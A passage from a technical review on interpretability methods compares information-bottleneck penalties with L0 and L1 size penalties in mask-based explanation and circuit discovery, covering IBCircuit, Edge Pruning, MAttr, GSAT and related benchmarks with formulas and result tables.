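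The loss is the KL divergence between the outputs of the original model and the noisy model, plus β times the information penalty. Training adjusts all the mask values together over 1,300 passes through the data for heads, or 3,000 for edges. The circuit is the k components with the highest mask values, where the user chooses k. The loss uses the model's own output, so nobody has to write corrupted prompts for training.

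### An error in the printed penalty

The paper's main text gives the information penalty for n components as

−(log A)/n + (A² + B² − 1)/(2n),

with A = −Σ(1 − λ) and B = Σ λ(h − μ)/σ. Mask values lie between 0 and 1, so A is negative and its logarithm does not exist.

The appendix shows where the error comes from. It correctly derives the information term for each component, with the same formula as for image heatmaps, and averages it over the components. The last step then replaces the sum of the logarithms with the logarithm of a sum, and the sums of squares with squares of sums. For two heads with mask values of 0.5, the logarithms should contribute 2 × 0.69 = 1.39 nats before averaging, but the printed formula takes the logarithm of −1, which is not a real number.

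Dropping the minus sign doesn't fix the formula. The terms in A would then be lowest at A = 1, when the noise weights of all the heads add up to 1. In GPT-2 small, the average mask value would then be 0.993, so the penalty would favour keeping almost everything. But Bian and colleagues found that a larger β lowered the average mask value, as it would with the correct sum, so the error is probably in the write-up rather than the experiments.

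### What the information is about

Bian and colleagues write the penalised quantity as I(G;C), the mutual information between the model's whole computation graph G and the circuit C. This expression makes sense only if G stands for the model's activations, which vary from prompt to prompt. The graph of a trained model is fixed, so its mutual information with C would be zero. Under this reading, the penalty limits how much the noisy activations reveal about the clean ones across the prompts for the task.

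The mask is the same for every prompt, so it contains no information about any particular prompt and can't signal its answer in the way described in the previous section.

A fixed mask also simplifies the penalty. Unusual activations cost more, as in the image heatmaps, but here μ and σ come from the same batch as h. The squared distance (h − μ)²/σ² therefore averages exactly 1, and the average cost in nats is

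−log(1 − λ) − λ(1 − λ).

IBCircuit's average information penalty depends only on the mask value λ. For every head, it is 0.64 bits per activation at λ = 0.5 and 3.19 bits at λ = 0.9. At the same mask value, a head that carries the name "Mary" is therefore penalized as much as one that carries punctuation. On average, then, IBCircuit penalizes the size of the mask, as an L1 penalty would, although its penalty rises much more steeply near λ = 1. Only the other term in the loss, which measures the match with the original output, distinguishes useful heads from useless ones.

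### Swapping the penalty and the noise

Bian and colleagues tested both parts of their design on the Greater-Than task. A prompt might be "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 41. They measured the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones, which they call Greater Probability, and the KL divergence from the original model's output.

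In one test, IBCircuit kept the Gaussian noise but replaced the information penalty with Subnetwork Probing's L0-type penalty. The two versions did about equally well with fewer than 20 heads, but with more heads the L0-type penalty did clearly worse on both measures. This comparison favours the information penalty, and it is rare in changing little except the penalty. However, Subnetwork Probing designed its penalty for gates that can close completely, and IBCircuit's mask values never reach zero. IBCircuit's penalty is also only a function of the mask values, so the result is better evidence that the penalty's steep shape helps than that measuring information does.

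In another test, Bian and colleagues kept the information penalty but replaced the Gaussian noise with hard-concrete gates. The gates gave a better Greater Probability for circuits with fewer than about 45 heads, and the noise did better for larger ones. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite order, but the surrounding argument makes sense only with the order given here.) They give less weight to the small circuits because, at that size, every method's outputs were far from the original model's. That is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce the model, but 45 heads is almost a third of GPT-2 small, and a person trying to understand a circuit would want far fewer.

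Training IBCircuit without the information penalty only slightly worsened the match between the heads it selected and a circuit that researchers had already mapped by hand for IOI. Removing the term that preserves the output made the match much worse. Adding noise while preserving the output seems to be enough to rank most of the heads on this task.

### Results against ACDC and attribution patching

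IBCircuit recovered the hand-mapped IOI circuit better than ACDC, attribution patching and Subnetwork Probing did. On Greater-Than, ACDC recovered the known circuit better.

The performance tests gave similar results for heads. On IOI, IBCircuit reached a higher logit difference than the other methods with few heads, but a lower one above 90 heads. On Greater-Than, it was comparable to ACDC above 70 heads and worse with few heads, where a circuit is most useful. Bian and colleagues suggest that Greater-Than is harder for IBCircuit because it has many correct answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the edge version of IBCircuit beat both ACDC and EAP on the same task. Even with very few edges, its Greater Probability stayed above 50% and its KL divergence below 0.15.

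The largest model tested was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters and about 2.2 million edges. On IOI, with 30,000 to 70,000 edges kept, IBCircuit roughly matched one of two gradient-based methods and beat the other. These were EAP and EAP-IG, a more accurate variant that averages gradients over several steps. The paper names EAP as both the method IBCircuit matched and the one it beat, so it is unclear which is which. Both GPT-2 models date from 2019 and are tiny by current standards. These results don't show whether the method would work on a recent model, or on a task that doesn't fit a simple template.

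### Pruning edges with an L0 penalty

Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues' method, is a stronger size-based competitor that Bian and colleagues left out of their comparison. It learns a hard-concrete gate z for every edge. The input to a node is the sum, over all earlier nodes, of

z y + (1 − z) ỹ,

where y is the earlier node's output for the real prompt and ỹ is its output for a corrupted prompt. With noise in place of ỹ, this would be IBCircuit's formula for edges.

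Edge Pruning's loss is the KL divergence from the original output plus a term that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. Training gradually raises the target and adjusts the term's weights to enforce it. GraphMask instead limits how much the output can change. Edge Pruning also needs a second set of gates that can remove all of a node's outgoing edges together, because it had trouble reaching very small circuits with edge gates alone.

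The table shows results for GPT-2 small on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates. Each method kept 3.4% of the edges, and lower KL is better.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | KL, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

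The three methods gave closer results on simpler tasks, such as IOI with a single template. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that scoring edges one at a time works well enough on these tasks, while harder tasks depend more on how edges combine.

Bhaskar and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and 3.9 million edges, to find circuits that evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". When the prompt contained only instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges got 79% of the answers right, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt included worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges got 87% right, compared with 89%. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. The run used 32 high-end graphics cards. The researchers acknowledge that even a circuit this sparse is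 hard to interpret.

Penalising the number of parts also works when the model itself is unusually sparse. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes training masks to switch single activations on or off. The training loss is the prediction loss plus the number of activations kept. At every level of performance, this method produced much smaller circuits than ranking the activations by attribution scores.

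### Learned masks on a shared benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing circuit methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters. It measures a circuit's faithfulness as a ratio, which is 0 if the logit difference matches that of the model with every component replaced and 1 if it matches that of the full model. The CPR score averages this ratio over circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model, and higher is better. The CMD score averages the distance between the ratio and 1, so lower is better.

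One of the methods they tested, Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS), learns a mask with an L1 penalty, and it did no better than EAP-IG, a good gradient method. On IOI, both methods had a CMD of 0.03 for GPT-2 small, where lower is better. For Qwen-2.5, a model with 0.5 billion parameters, UGS scored 0.03 and EAP-IG 0.02 on IOI, and 0.20 and 0.08 on multiple-choice questions. UGS needed too much memory for the larger models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a public competition on the same benchmark later that year, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

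In September 2026, the benchmark's leading method was MAttr, which puts no penalty on the mask. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Matryoshka attribution*. At each training step, MAttr draws a random number k and shifts all the mask values so that they add up to k, so the mask learns a single ranking that has to work at every circuit size. MAttr averaged a CPR of 5.6 on the benchmark's private test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues also trained masks with L1 and L0 penalties at many strengths and picked the best fit for each circuit size, but this gave worse results than MAttr and took about 50 times as much computation.

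However, MAttr's CPR of 5.6 is well above 1, the score of a circuit that behaves exactly like the model at every size. MAttr's circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, probably because they leave out components that work against it. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared MAttr with their own method, JuntaLearner, across 12 combinations of model and task. Measured by 1 − CMD, where a perfect match scores 1, JuntaLearner averaged about 0.76 and MAttr about 0.08. Arora and colleagues had noted that CPR can reward overshooting and added a measure based on how often a circuit prefers the right answer. On that measure, MAttr was best or close behind Integrated Gradients, depending on the kind of component.

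Bian and colleagues count a larger logit difference as better, so this measure has the same weakness as CPR. Their KL divergence does penalise overshooting. None of these three later studies tested IBCircuit, so how it compares with current methods is unknown.

### Backup components

A circuit that can perform a task may still omit components that the model uses. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe this problem with logic gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. If a later component works whenever either of two earlier ones is active, the three form an OR gate. A mask trained to preserve the output with as few edges as possible needs only one of the two earlier components, and which one it keeps may vary between runs. Similarly, if a review praises a film five times, a sparse explanation may keep only one instance of praise. Chen and colleagues find the missing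 edges with a second search, which starts from the corrupted prompt and restores components until the right answer returns.

In GPT-2 small, some heads copy the right name to the output during IOI, and backup heads take over if those fail. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the main heads alone, the logit difference fell by only 0.14 because the backups compensated. Replacing the backups lowered it by 0.74, so ranking heads by these drops would put the backups first. When they stopped later components from compensating, the drops were 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

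JuntaLearner learns which sets of heads do the most damage when replaced, whereas MAttr learns which heads preserve the output when everything else is replaced. MAttr preserved the output better in eight of 15 combinations of model and task, and JuntaLearner damaged it more in 12. Neither method penalises size or information, so this difference comes from what each mask is trained to do.

### What replaces a removed component

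The choice of replacement affects which components belong in the circuit. Common choices are zero, the component's average output, Gaussian noise, and its output for another prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed this with a tiny transformer whose correct circuit is known because researchers compiled it from a program. At each position in a text, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text. That edge belongs in the circuit if the replacement is zero, which erases the position, but not if the replacement comes from another text, which changes nothing. Three search methods that had seemed to make mistakes on this model recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the same replacement to run the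 search and to define the correct circuit.

For IOI, the choice of replacement for a head's output determines which task the circuit performs. Replacing the output with zeros removes everything the head contributes, so the circuit must include the components that establish that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with its average over IOI prompts preserves that information, which all the prompts share, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. IBCircuit's noise is centred on the average, so it also preserves much of what the prompts share.

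The replacement value can also harm the model's predictions itself. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), which also introduced UGS, distinguishes deleting information from "spoofing", or inserting false information. Replacing a head's output for a sentence about Mary with its output for a sentence about Nora deletes "Mary" and inserts "Nora". To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant value that harms the model's predictions least. For the median component on IOI, this value did 11% as much harm as zeros, 33% as much as the average and 18% as much as values from a random prompt. Much of a component's apparent importance may therefore come from the replacement.

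A corrupted prompt disrupts the model less because it shares most of its words with the original, but it doesn't remove all the information about the original. If both prompts use the same sentence template, the replacement still contains information about the template. Noise drawn independently of the prompt contains no information about the prompt, so IBCircuit can bound the information that passes through a noisy component. The mask value in Edge Pruning doesn't provide such a bound.

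*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) directly compares noise with other replacements for finding the backup heads for IOI in GPT-2 small. Replacing one head at a time and ranking the heads by the effect gave an AUC of 0.60 with zeros, 0.75 with averages, 0.69 with values from other prompts and 0.70 with Gaussian noise. The paper's own method, which measures how much more a head matters once other heads are removed, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four replacements.

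A method scores worse when the search and the test replace removed components with different values. Mueller and colleagues ran EAP on IOI with GPT-2 small and tested the circuits with corrupted prompts. EAP's CMD, where lower is better, was 0.03 when the search also used corrupted prompts and 0.29 when it used averages. IBCircuit has this disadvantage in all of its paper's performance tests, because it learns its mask with noise but the tests replace removed components with outputs from corrupted prompts. In Greater-Than, the corrupted prompt changes only the last two digits of the starting year, to "01", while noise also disrupts whatever else varies between the prompts. IBCircuit may therefore use part of a small circuit for heads that the test doesn't require.

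## What the two kinds of penalty have in common and where they differ

The table compares five information bottleneck methods with four methods that limit size.

| Method | Masked parts | Randomness | Penalty | Model being explained | Final explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA | Activations for one image | Gaussian noise | KL from a Gaussian fitted to the layer | Fixed | Heatmap in bits |
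| Sparse IB | Sentences | On/off sampling | KL from a keep rate of 0.2 to 0.4 | Trained with the selector | Top share r |
| GSAT | Edges or nodes | On/off sampling | KL from a keep rate of 0.5 or 0.7 | Trained with the selector | Ranking; the user picks a number |
| TimeX++ | Time steps | On/off sampling | KL from a keep rate of 0.5, plus a term for unbroken stretches | Fixed | Ranking |
| IBCircuit | Attention heads or edges | Gaussian noise | KL from a Gaussian fitted to the batch | Fixed | Top k |
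| L2X | Words or patches | Random choice of k parts | None; k is fixed | Fixed, but a second network imitates it | Top k |
| GNNExplainer | Edges | None | L1 plus entropy | Fixed | Threshold set by a size K |
| GraphMask | Messages along edges | On/off gates | L0 | Fixed | All open gates |
| Sparse Norm-C | Sentences | On/off sampling | L0 above a limit | Trained with the selector | Top share r |

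Only IBA and GraphMask produce an explanation without someone choosing how much to show. With the other methods, someone sets the explanation's size at the last step, whichever penalty the training used. The penalty can then affect the explanation only by changing how the parts are ranked and, in built-in methods, what the predictor learned.

Paranjape and colleagues fix the share of sentences kept because sampling a mask would give a different explanation on each run, and because a method could otherwise improve its score by rescaling its keep probabilities without ordering the sentences any better. Work on circuits also suggests that order matters more than exact scores. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the fast gradient estimates of edge attribution patching explain only about 27% of the variance in the effects that activation patching measures on one task. Edge attribution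 patching still recovers known circuits better than ACDC, a slower search method.

### The KL penalty as L0 plus a reward for randomness

For an on/off mask with keep probability p and reference rate r, the KL penalty is

KL(p‖r) = p log(1/r) + (1 − p) log[1/(1 − r)] − h(p),

where h(p) is the entropy of the on/off choice. Collecting the terms in p gives

KL(p‖r) = log[1/(1 − r)] + p log[(1 − r)/r] − h(p).

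The first term is a constant, so it doesn't affect training. The second, summed over the parts, is an expected L0 penalty with weight log[(1 − r)/r]. The third lowers the total penalty when the selector's choices are more random. The L0 weight equals the penalty for always keeping a part minus the penalty for always dropping it. At r = 0.1 it is 3.32 − 0.15 = 3.17 bits, at r = 0.2 it is 2 bits, and at r = 0.5 it is zero. At GSAT's usual rate of 0.7 it is −1.22 bits, so the L0 term favors keeping edges.

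For on/off masks, this information penalty adds only a reward for entropy to an L0 penalty, whatever the reference rate r. Any L0 weight combined with any positive reward for entropy corresponds to some choice of r and β. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer use the same two terms but penalize entropy instead of rewarding it.

The sign matters for ranking. Take a simplified case in which keeping a part lowers the prediction loss by b nats, whatever else gets through. An L0 penalty with weight λ then sets the keep probability to 1 if b is greater than λ and to 0 if it is smaller. With the KL penalty, the best keep probability satisfies

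log[p/(1 − p)] = log[r/(1 − r)] + b/β.

| Benefit b, in nats | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep probability, KL with r = 0.2 and β = 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Keep probability, L0 with λ = 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the user asks for the single most important part, the KL version gives the part with a benefit of 4, while the L0 version has a tie between that part and the one with a benefit of 2. In practice, L0 training stops before the probabilities reach 0 and 1, so they still rank the parts, but the ranking depends partly on how quickly each probability moved. This plausibly explains why the KL term beat an L1 penalty in the GSAT experiments, which scored only the ranking of the edges. Paranjape and colleagues hint at something similar in a footnote, noting that the slope of the KL term, unlike that of the norm, changes with the keep probability.

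### The limit in which the KL penalty becomes L0

Lowering the reference rate r makes the reward for entropy less important, provided that β shrinks too. If β stays fixed while r approaches zero, the penalty for keeping a part grows without limit, and the mask drops every part. If β log(1/r) instead stays fixed at a value λ, then β = λ/log(1/r) goes to zero, and so do the penalty for dropping a part and the reward for entropy. The remaining penalty is λp for each part, or λ E‖m‖₀ for the whole mask, which is the expected L0 penalty.

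The convergence is slow because β shrinks only with the logarithm of r. The table gives the weighted penalty for one part, with λ = 1.

| Reference rate r | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Expected L0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Even at a reference rate of one in a million, the penalty on a selector that is equally likely to keep or drop an input is 10% lower than it would be under L0. Sparse IB and GSAT use reference rates far above the limit of zero.

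Changing the reference rate r also changes the strength of the penalty. Paranjape and colleagues kept β at 1 and tried values of r from 0.05 to 0.5. Over that range, the penalty for always keeping a sentence falls from 4.32 bits to 1 bit. Their r is therefore both a target length and a weight on length, whereas λ in a plain L0 penalty is only a weight.

### Gaussian noise, between L0 and L1

Masks with Gaussian noise have no keep probability, but their information penalty can also act as a size penalty. Dai, Zhu and Wipf (2018), in *Compressing Neural Networks using the Variational Information Bottleneck*, showed this for a different task, removing neurons to make a network smaller. They multiply each neuron's output by μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and learn μ and σ. After they fit the variance of the reference distribution and drop one term, the penalty for a neuron is proportional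 to

log(1 + μ²/σ²).

The information penalty is zero when μ is zero, because then only noise gets through, and it rises more and more slowly as the signal grows relative to the noise. Penalties of this shape favour a few strong neurons over many weak ones.

Dai and colleagues then approximated the prediction loss with a quadratic upper bound and solved for the best amount of noise. That leaves a penalty on μ alone. Its shape depends on ω, which is the bottleneck's weight divided by the curvature of the loss (how sharply the loss responds to the neuron). When ω is 0.01, raising μ from 0 to 1 increases the penalty about four times as much as raising it from 1 to 2, so the penalty resembles L0, which is the same for every nonzero value. When ω is 100, the two increases are nearly equal, as they would be under L1. Unlike a fixed L0 or L1 penalty, this one adapts to each neuron and is strict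 where the loss is sensitive to the neuron and gentler where the loss is flat. Dai and colleagues argue that this lowers the risk of removing a neuron too early.

Without the dropped term, the training loss is no longer strictly a bound on information. The paper describes the bottleneck as "a form of loose inspiration for a candidate energy function" and justifies the loss by its effects on sparsity.

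In their experiments, they adjusted the penalty until accuracy roughly matched the best published result, then compared network sizes. On handwritten digits, their method kept 3.6% of a small network's weights, against 10.0% for the better of two L0 methods and 23.1% for an L1-type method, with error rates between 1.6% and 1.8%. On a second network, one of the competing methods kept slightly fewer weights than theirs. The figures for the competing methods came from those methods' own papers, so training details may account for some of the gap. The results also concern only compression, and a neuron that the network needs may still have no meaning that a person can recognize.

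### Copies

The two penalties would differ more if the information term measured mutual information exactly. Suppose each input contains two copies of a fair coin flip. Keeping one copy or both lets 1 bit through, so the mutual information is the same either way, but keeping the second copy raises the L0 penalty from 1 to 2.

Like L0, the practical bounds of Sparse IB and IBA penalize an exact copy of a part that is already kept, because their reference distributions treat the parts as independent. The copy's content would add nothing to the penalty if the reference distribution predicted each part from the parts already kept.

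Keeping the second copy adds nothing to the information penalty only if the selector always keeps the first. If it keeps each copy independently half the time, at least one survives 75% of the time, so 0.75 bits get through, compared with 0.5 bits for a single copy kept half the time.

True mutual information is the same whether one copy or both are shown, so it doesn't favour showing both, either. L0 always removes one of them, and chance may decide which. An exact bottleneck would favour dropping a paraphrase, because a second way of praising a film adds information about the review even when it adds none about the verdict. A better estimate of the information would therefore not help anyone who wants to see all the evidence.

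### Rich and trivial parts

Suppose a film review has a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon and one sentence, and either is enough to determine the verdict. The sentence is equally likely to be any of 1,024, half of them positive, so both verdicts are equally common. The L0 penalty is 1 for either the icon or the sentence, so it doesn't favor one over the other. The icon contains 1 bit and the sentence 10, so the exact bottleneck score is higher for the icon, at 1 − β, than for the sentence, at 1 − 10β.

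Of the practical penalties, IBA's is closest to this because it depends on both the activations and the mask. Sparse IB's penalty is the same for the icon and the sentence.

Penalizing information content isn't always what a reader would want. If every review on a website ends with the same 50-word legal notice, the notice contains no information about the particular review. An exact bottleneck could keep it without increasing the penalty, so an explanation with few bits could still be long and tedious. A size penalty would remove the notice. Someone new to the site also has to read the notice before knowing they can ignore it, so the number of words may better measure their effort.

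### How the matched comparisons were set up

Three experiments replaced an information penalty with a size penalty and kept the rest of the method mostly unchanged. In each case, the researchers had designed the information bottleneck method themselves. That doesn't make the results wrong, but people usually know best how to tune their own method, so it matters how they tuned the alternative.

In the text experiments, Paranjape and colleagues tuned both kinds of penalty fairly, trying ten reference rates for Sparse IB and weights from 0.0001 to 1 for the L0 penalties. They used the same relaxation temperature for all methods. But only Sparse IB's penalty discouraged keeping too little of the text, so the methods differed in more than the kind of penalty.

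The tuning is most transparent in the graph comparison, where Miao and colleagues show results for both penalties across the whole range of settings. But all the data came from one synthetic family, Spurious-Motif, where the correct pattern is always small and connected.

Their broader comparison with post-hoc methods is less even-handed. For GSAT and the other built-in methods, they report results from the training pass with the best validation accuracy. For GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask, they report results from the last pass, although they had found that explanations from PGExplainer and GraphMask can get worse as training continues. They tuned GNNExplainer using known correct explanations, which helped it, but ran the other two with the settings their inventors recommended.

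Scores also depended on which network was being explained. PGExplainer's published AUC on Mutag was 87.3 for one selected network, while Miao and colleagues obtained an average of 60.9 over ten independently trained networks. GSAT scored 99.6, higher than both, but the 26-point gap between the two PGExplainer evaluations is larger than many of the differences between methods.

Bian and colleagues compared circuits with equal numbers of heads, so neither penalty could do better just by keeping more heads. But they tested only one task on one small model. They also compared the two versions across circuit sizes instead of penalty weights, and the L0-type penalty may have needed a different weight once combined with Gaussian noise.

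Independent researchers have compared GSAT with SMGNN, and Sparse IB with SPECTRA. The methods in each pair also differ in their use of random masks, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the penalty.

Circuit methods are now easier to compare independently. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented IBCircuit in a library with 12 other search methods and tested it on models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Seth and colleagues recommend a gradient-based method, EAP-IG, as the default. Researchers could use the library to compare IBCircuit with gradient-based and search methods on newer models, but they can't yet use it to isolate the effect of the penalty, because none of the other 12 methods trains a mask with a size penalty. Seth and colleagues also warn that changing what replaces a removed component can reverse the ranking of methods, so they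 report several tests instead of one score.

The formula for the KL penalty suggests a cleaner experiment for on/off masks. Researchers could train the same selector with the loss

prediction loss + λ Σ p − η Σ h(p)

and vary λ and η separately. Setting η to zero gives the plain L0 penalty, every positive η gives a KL penalty with some reference rate, and a negative η gives a penalty like GNNExplainer's. If the best results occur at a positive η, randomness in the mask deserves the credit. If they occur near zero, the information penalty adds nothing useful beyond L0.

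### Scoring at equal retained information

Methods that keep different amounts of the input are hard to score fairly, even in a well-matched experiment. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in a test for language models. The test keeps each word of a prompt with a probability equal to its importance score and sets the numbers that represent the other words to zero. It then measures how much the model's output distribution changes. The sufficiency score is 1 if the distribution stays the same and 0 if it changes at least as much as it would with the whole prompt blanked out.

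A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more words and so changes the output less. On film reviews, random importance scores kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients, an established method, kept 18. The random scores did better on sufficiency, with 0.132 compared to 0.089 for Integrated Gradients.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every importance score to a power chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of the words. This doesn't change how the words rank by importance. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the curve.

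Mask methods such as GSAT would need the same correction. Suppose GSAT gives six of a graph's 30 edges a keep probability of 0.95 and the other 24 a probability of 0.7, so that it keeps 75% of the edges on average. A method trained with an L1 penalty might keep 20%, which would make its predictions worse even if it ranked the edges just as well. Raising GSAT's probabilities to the power 7.2 lowers its average to 20%, with the six important edges at 0.69 and the others at 0.08.

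With the correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both language models tested, averaging 0.43 and 0.37 against 0.51 and 0.47 for the best methods. But on comprehensiveness, which is tested by removing the highest-scoring words, random scores still beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods did better than random only when the test kept or removed more than half the words. Short explanations use far fewer words than that, so the test isn't yet much use for judging them. Huang and Chan don't know whether the methods rank the top words badly or the models need more context.

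They hold the expected share of words equal, although they call it retained information. As the icon and the sentence show, two selections of the same length can contain very different numbers of bits. Comparing methods at equal length judges them by what a size penalty controls. Judging them by what an information penalty is supposed to control would mean comparing them at equal bits, which requires a reference distribution that both sides accept. A poor reference distribution inflates the number of bits, so the choice of distribution could determine which method scores better. Equal length is more practical for explanations that people read, but the tests should cover a range of lengths because the methods' ranking can change with length.

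Huang and Chan did not test any method that trains a mask with either kind of penalty. Their attribution method came first on comprehensiveness, but they acknowledge that it may do worse on tests that depend on the order of a few top words.

### Sparsity inside the bottleneck

Choosing a suitable reference distribution can also make an information penalty favour sparse results. *Relevant sparse codes with variational information bottleneck* (Chalk, Marre and Tkacik, 2016) replaces the usual Gaussian with a Student-t distribution, which gives large values a much higher probability.

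Part of the information penalty is the negative log-probability of the code under the reference distribution. With a standard Gaussian, one value of 10 raises this term by 50 nats compared with a value of zero, and 100 values of 1 also raise it by 50 nats in total. The term is therefore the same whether the signal is concentrated or spread out, much like a squared L2 penalty. With the Cauchy distribution, the most heavy-tailed common case of the Student-t, one value of 10 adds 4.6 nats and 100 values of 1 add 69, so the penalty is much smaller when the signal is concentrated.

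Chalk and colleagues tested this on small artificial images, each made of three bars with added noise. The bottleneck had to retain information about the clean image. With the Student-t reference, the learned features looked like the original bars, and each tended to be either strongly active or nearly inactive. The features learned with the Gaussian reference did not look like the bars. The sparse Student-t version also retained slightly more information about the clean image at the same level of compression. Sparsity helped here because each image contained only a few bars.

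Samaddar, Madireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity-Inducing Categorical Prior Improves Robustness of the Information Bottleneck*, made the size of the code itself random. For each input, a network chooses a number d, and only the first d numbers in the code are active. The penalty has two parts:

E[KL(q(z|x,d)‖p₀(z|d))] + KL(q(d|x)‖p₀(d)).

The first term of the penalty measures the information in the active numbers, and the second measures how unusual it is to use that many of them, a count called d. If an input always uses ten numbers that carry 0.5 nats each, and the reference distribution gives d = 10 a probability of 5%, the penalty is 5 + 3 = 8 nats. An input that needs less detail can use a shorter code, so nobody has to choose one length for the whole dataset. Samaddar and colleagues report better accuracy and robustness than with a fixed-length bottleneck on handwritten digits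 and two sets of photographs.

People can't interpret the numbers in either code, so neither method explains a prediction in its current form. A text version of the variable-length method could select sentences instead of numbers and penalize both their count and their content. It would first have to order the sentences from most to least useful, since it would select only the first d.
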